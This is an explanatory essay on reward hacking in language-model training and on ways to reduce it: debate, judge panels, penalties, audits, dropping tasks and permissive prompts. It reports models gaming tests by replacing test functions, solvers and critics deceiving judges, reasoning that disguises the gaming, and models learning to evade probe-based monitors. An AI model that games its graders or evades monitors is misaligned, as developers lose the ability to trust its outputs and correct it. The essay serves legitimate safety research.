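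Researchers often discover mistakes later, when other results contradict them. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. In training, a correction comes too late if the model has already received its reward. Developers can wait for the outcome before scoring a forecast of next month's sales, but waiting helps less with policy advice, because nobody sees what the rejected policy would have done.

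Proof-like tasks protect the rest of a model's training less if the model treats them differently from other tasks. Suppose no proofs are exploitable, but 30% of research and policy tasks are, as in the last row of the first table. A model that takes one approach to all its tasks would mostly keep doing the task until research and policy made up just over half of its training. A model that can tell the two kinds of task apart would aim to satisfy the rater on research and policy whatever their share of its training, because the advantage of doing so on those tasks is 0.18.

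## Ways to shrink the incentive, and what each costs

Developers can shrink the reward advantage of gaming by improving the rater or dropping some of the tasks, so that fewer tasks are exploitable. They can also punish the gaming they catch, so that each exploit earns less reward. Giving the model permission to game its rater leaves the advantage in place but can change what else the model learns from gaming.

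### Debate training

In debate training, one copy of a model answers a question and another copy argues against the answer before a judge scores it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tested this on competition mathematics in August 2026. A model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both the solver and the critic, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the solver's final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If it voted to accept the answer six times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never changed during training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

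Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained passages that imitated the judge or another participant. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
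|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers, or about 45%. That percentage is uncertain because the researchers trained only one model on correct answers. The steadier accuracy may matter more in practice, since developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

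The critic also learned to mislead the judge. It earned reward whenever the judge rejected an answer, whether or not the answer was wrong, so it quibbled over the wording of problems and wrote in bold and capital letters. The researchers had told it to confirm correct answers, but late in training it rarely did. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, but this limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

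Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training, so a dishonest critic does harm only when it makes the judge's verdicts worse. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

Debate also makes training slower. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

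A critic is most useful when it can find flaws that the judge would miss but can confirm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on five pairings of models and tasks, without training on the results, and found that it improved the judge's verdicts in three. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Debate adds little for tasks with a reliable verifier. It could add more for research or policy advice, but nobody has shown that the results in mathematics carry over.

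Developers could detect a failing debate by mixing in questions with known answers and checking whether the judge's verdicts still match those answers. Other warning signs are a critic that wins nearly every time and a judge whose reasoning keeps getting shorter.

### Several judges

Averaging several judges' scores can also reduce the number of exploitable tasks. Suppose five judges compare the shop owner's two programs. A judge who notices the guessed dates scores the honest program 0.5 higher, and one who misses them scores the guessing program 0.2 higher.

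| Judges who miss the guessed dates | Average lead of the honest program |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.36 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.08 |
| 4 of 5 | −0.06 |
| 5 of 5 | −0.20 |

The panel removes the incentive to guess if no more than three of its five judges make the mistake. If all five make it, guessing brings the same reward as it did with one judge.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

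effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the tests, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no panel, however large, would be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent judges.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a mistake all the judges share can't be detected from their scores alone. If five judges give an answer 0.8, it may deserve 0.8, or it may deserve 0.4 and all five may have overrated it. Sending the answers that judges disagree about to human reviewers would therefore find many individual mistakes but miss the shared ones, which are the most rewarding to exploit.

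Afrin and Shihab also compared a panel of five judges with a single judge. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and the judges picked the answer with the highest average score. The panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. More elaborate ways of weighting the judges did no better than a plain average. The test only involved selecting among existing answers, and training would search much harder for answers that fool the whole panel.

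Five judges cost about five times as much as one. They are worth the money when an audit shows that they make different mistakes, which is more likely if they work differently, as software tests and an AI judge do. If the judges agree more and more during training while an outside check shows no improvement, the model has probably found a mistake they share.

### Larger penalties for gaming

If raters catch only some exploits, developers can penalise those heavily enough to outweigh the gains from the exploits raters miss. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, calls this "skewed reinforcement" and proposes it for the kinds of misbehaviour that are hardest to detect.

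Suppose raters catch 10% of exploits and each successful one earns 0.6 more than honest work. An exploit stops paying when

0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × penalty < 0

The penalty must therefore exceed 5.4, measured as a loss from the honest score. The next table repeats the calculation for other catch rates and shows how much honest work would lose if raters wrongly flagged 1% of it.

| Exploits caught | Penalty needed | Average loss on each honest task |
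|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 0.054 |
| 5% | 11.4 | 0.114 |
| 1% | 59.4 | 0.594 |

These penalties are slightly too low, because honest work on the exploitable tasks also risks a false alarm. Allowing for that raises the penalty at a 10% catch rate from 5.4 to 6. At a 1% catch rate, no penalty is large enough, since raters flag honest work as often as gaming.

False alarms also give a model an incentive to learn to look innocent. With a penalty of 5.4, a model that never triggered a false alarm would gain 0.054 per task, more than the average of 0.03 per task that gaming was worth in the example of 1,000 tasks. Looking innocent also makes real exploits harder to catch. If it cuts the model's chance of being caught from 10% to 5%, each exploit earns 0.3 more than honest work on average, even with the penalty.

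Some training algorithms cancel the effect of a large penalty. GRPO usually rescales the scores in each group, so one gaming answer grouped with seven equally scored honest ones gets about 2.65 if the rater misses it and −2.65 if the rater catches it, however large the penalty. If raters catch 10% of such answers, the average is about 2.1, so training still favours gaming. In this simple case, raters would have to catch more than half of them for training to discourage gaming.

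Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested penalties on a four-billion-parameter model that could earn full reward on programming problems by replacing the function that ran the tests. They penalised outputs flagged by either an AI judge or a probe, which is a small classifier that runs on a model's internal activity. Most of the models trained with these penalties still learned to game the tests.

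Random mistakes did much less damage. The researchers built detectors that gave the right verdict 70% or 90% of the time and erred at random, and these prevented gaming at least as well as real detectors of the same or higher accuracy. With the 90% version, gaming earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, even though only about 35% of honest attempts solved the problem. The real detectors made mistakes that the model could learn to trigger. Under the AI judge, for example, 29% of gamed programs had explanations after the code, compared with 5% when nothing monitored the model.

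A detector can also stop working altogether. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared lowering the reward for flagged outputs with training the model directly to reduce the detector's signal. When the researchers ran a fixed set of labelled examples through the trained models, the detectors still flagged nearly all the gaming after training with lowered rewards, but none after direct training against the signal. Lowering the reward isn't always safe either, since Wong and colleagues found that it could teach a model to shift its internal activity away from what a probe detects.

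Replaying known examples of gaming is a good test of a detector that reads a model's internal activity. If the detector stops raising alarms during training but also misses the known examples, the lack of alarms isn't evidence that gaming has stopped. Developers need fresh audits to test detectors that read only the output. Large penalties make the most sense when false alarms are rare and the model can't predict which exploits will escape detection.

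### Audits that correct training

Auditors who check outputs at random come close to meeting those conditions. If they check 10% of outputs and recognise all gaming, they catch 10% of exploits, no matter how innocent the outputs look. They also provide information that the verifier can't.

Moya and colleagues prove that a verifier's feedback alone cannot reveal which outputs it wrongly accepts, or whether it wrongly accepts any. Imagine two training runs with the same verifier. In one, every output it accepts is correct, while in the other some are wrong. Both runs start from the same model and use the same random choices, so they produce the same first output and the verifier gives it the same verdict. The model then changes in the same way and produces the same next output, and this repeats throughout training. The two training records are therefore identical, so an alarm that relies only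 on them must go off in both runs or in neither.

Even when we know that some accepted outputs are wrong, the record doesn't show which ones. The verdicts would be the same if different accepted outputs were the wrong ones. A method that uses only the record therefore can't guarantee fewer wrong outputs without risking the loss of correct ones. This limit applies to the drift penalty, which depends only on the verifier and the model.

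The proof doesn't mean that every detector will fail. Someone who knows that the shop owner wants unclear dates listed separately can recognise a bad program without an audit. That knowledge, like an audit's findings, comes from outside the verifier.

Moya and colleagues use audits to correct training as it happens. They start with the gradient of the reward, the change in the model's parameters that raises the acceptance rate fastest. They also calculate the gradient for the wrongly accepted outputs that auditors have found, and push the model the opposite way. This push could make correct outputs rarer too, so they first remove the part of it that would change the acceptance rate:

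update = reward gradient − λ × (audited-error gradient − its part along the reward gradient)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction leaves the total of accepted outputs, correct and wrong, unchanged for the moment, so it can make the wrong ones rarer only by making the correct ones more common. This assumes that the verifier accepts every correct output.

They tested the correction on the digit-replacement task in which a model could earn full reward by copying a hint.

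| Accepted outputs audited | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% |
| All | 97.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the outputs probably worked so well because nearly all the gaming took the same form. Each copied hint that auditors found showed the model what was wrong with the other copied hints. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment had little in common, so auditing some of them would probably reveal less about the rest.

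Auditing a quarter of the accepted programs is also a lot of work. In a run of 164,000 programs, the size of the Python experiments described earlier, it would mean about 20,000 audits if the tests accepted half. Developers can audit fewer programs and give each audit more weight, but this makes the correction noisier, since at a rate of 1%, each error that auditors find has to count as a hundred.

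The correction trains the model to satisfy the auditors, so it can also teach the model to exploit their mistakes. Developers can watch for this by having different reviewers do some audits that aren't used in training. If errors fall in the training audits but not in the separate ones, the model may be learning to fool the training auditors.

Karnofsky suggests spending perhaps a hundred times the normal effort on each audit. If auditors find deception that the usual process missed, he thinks the company should look for a fundamental improvement to its methods rather than just penalise the behaviour. That advice fits rare, surprising failures better than known ones. Correcting mistakes through audits works best when they are common, similar to one another and clear to a careful reviewer.

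### Leaving out tasks that raters can't judge

Developers can also drop the tasks on which raters do worst. Suppose an audit of the 1,000 example tasks shows that 40 of the 50 exploitable ones belong to a group of 100. Without that group, 10 of the remaining 900 tasks are exploitable, and the average advantage falls from 0.03 to about 0.007. But this also removes 60 tasks that raters judged well enough, and the model loses whatever it would have learned from the whole group.

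Even if few exploitable tasks remain, they could teach a model to game many others. In a further experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained on only a fifth of their mathematics problems. A model's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at solving them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

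Bad examples can also enter the training data before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It kept only solutions that passed the tests, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Several models that hadn't learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone learned to do so when it followed this training, and two of them cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak. One Llama model still almost never cheated. Filtering with the same tests couldn't have removed the cheating solutions, because they had passed those tests.

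Wong and colleagues found that adding easier tasks also reduced gaming, both with and without a detector, though easy tasks teach a model less.

Developers could also train a fresh model to imitate a stronger one's work on a few well-supervised tasks. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* points out that imitation needs far fewer examples than reinforcement learning, so developers can check each one more carefully. The fresh model might still pick up any tendency the stronger one has to game raters, particularly if both started from the same base model.

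Leaving tasks out is the better choice when they are a small part of training and the model can learn the same skills elsewhere, but a poor one if people will use the model mainly for the excluded work. After training, developers can have experts assess a sample of the model's work on the excluded tasks. Poor but honest attempts would mean that the model didn't learn enough from the other tasks, while polished work with hidden faults would suggest that it learned to game feedback on those tasks and carried the habit over.

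### Permitting the rewarded behaviour

When developers can't fix a rater's mistakes, they can change the instructions to allow the model to exploit them, which researchers call inoculation prompting. The rater remains as inaccurate as before, but gaming no longer goes against the instructions. Jose and Stastny used "Your only goal is to pass the tests" as one of their instructions in the comparison described earlier, where permission kept gaming from spreading to a model's other behaviour.

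In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), instructions against gaming delayed and reduced it in four models but didn't prevent it. The models' written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing.

Giving the model permission to game the feedback is likely to make gaming more common during training. Under ordinary policy gradient, raising the starting odds of gaming from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 makes the model switch to it about 90 times as fast at the same advantage. The model then spends more of its training practising the exploit and less learning the task.

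Bad behaviour can also return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on trivia prompts that asked for obviously false answers, which the training examples gave. When they used the same instruction with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a different experiment, even an instruction to seek the truth could bring back the bad behaviour in a model trained to write insecure code.

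These models learned by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to bring the behaviour back produced internal activity similar to the training instruction's. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording.

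The benefit isn't certain either. Jose and Stastny mention a replication attempt by other researchers that found no measurable improvement. They also tried to teach the permission in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described gaming as acceptable. The model called gaming acceptable when asked, but after it learned to game the tests, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Asking a model whether gaming is acceptable is therefore a poor way to predict what it will learn.

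In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders and Alex go further and propose giving the model a harmless wish to score well on the task in front of it. Developers would do this before reinforcement learning, so that training would strengthen this wish instead of something more dangerous. When people later used the model, developers would tell it that it would get full marks whatever it did, leaving it no reason to game anything. The proposal depends on the model believing this and still having other reasons to do good work. It could also fail if the model had learned particular tricks as habits, because a habit doesn't depend on wanting a high score.

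Permissive instructions are most useful when developers know that a rater has loopholes, can't close them in time, and mainly want to stop the effects from spreading. Ordinary safety tests may miss problems in the resulting model, so developers also need to test it with prompts that resemble the training instruction.
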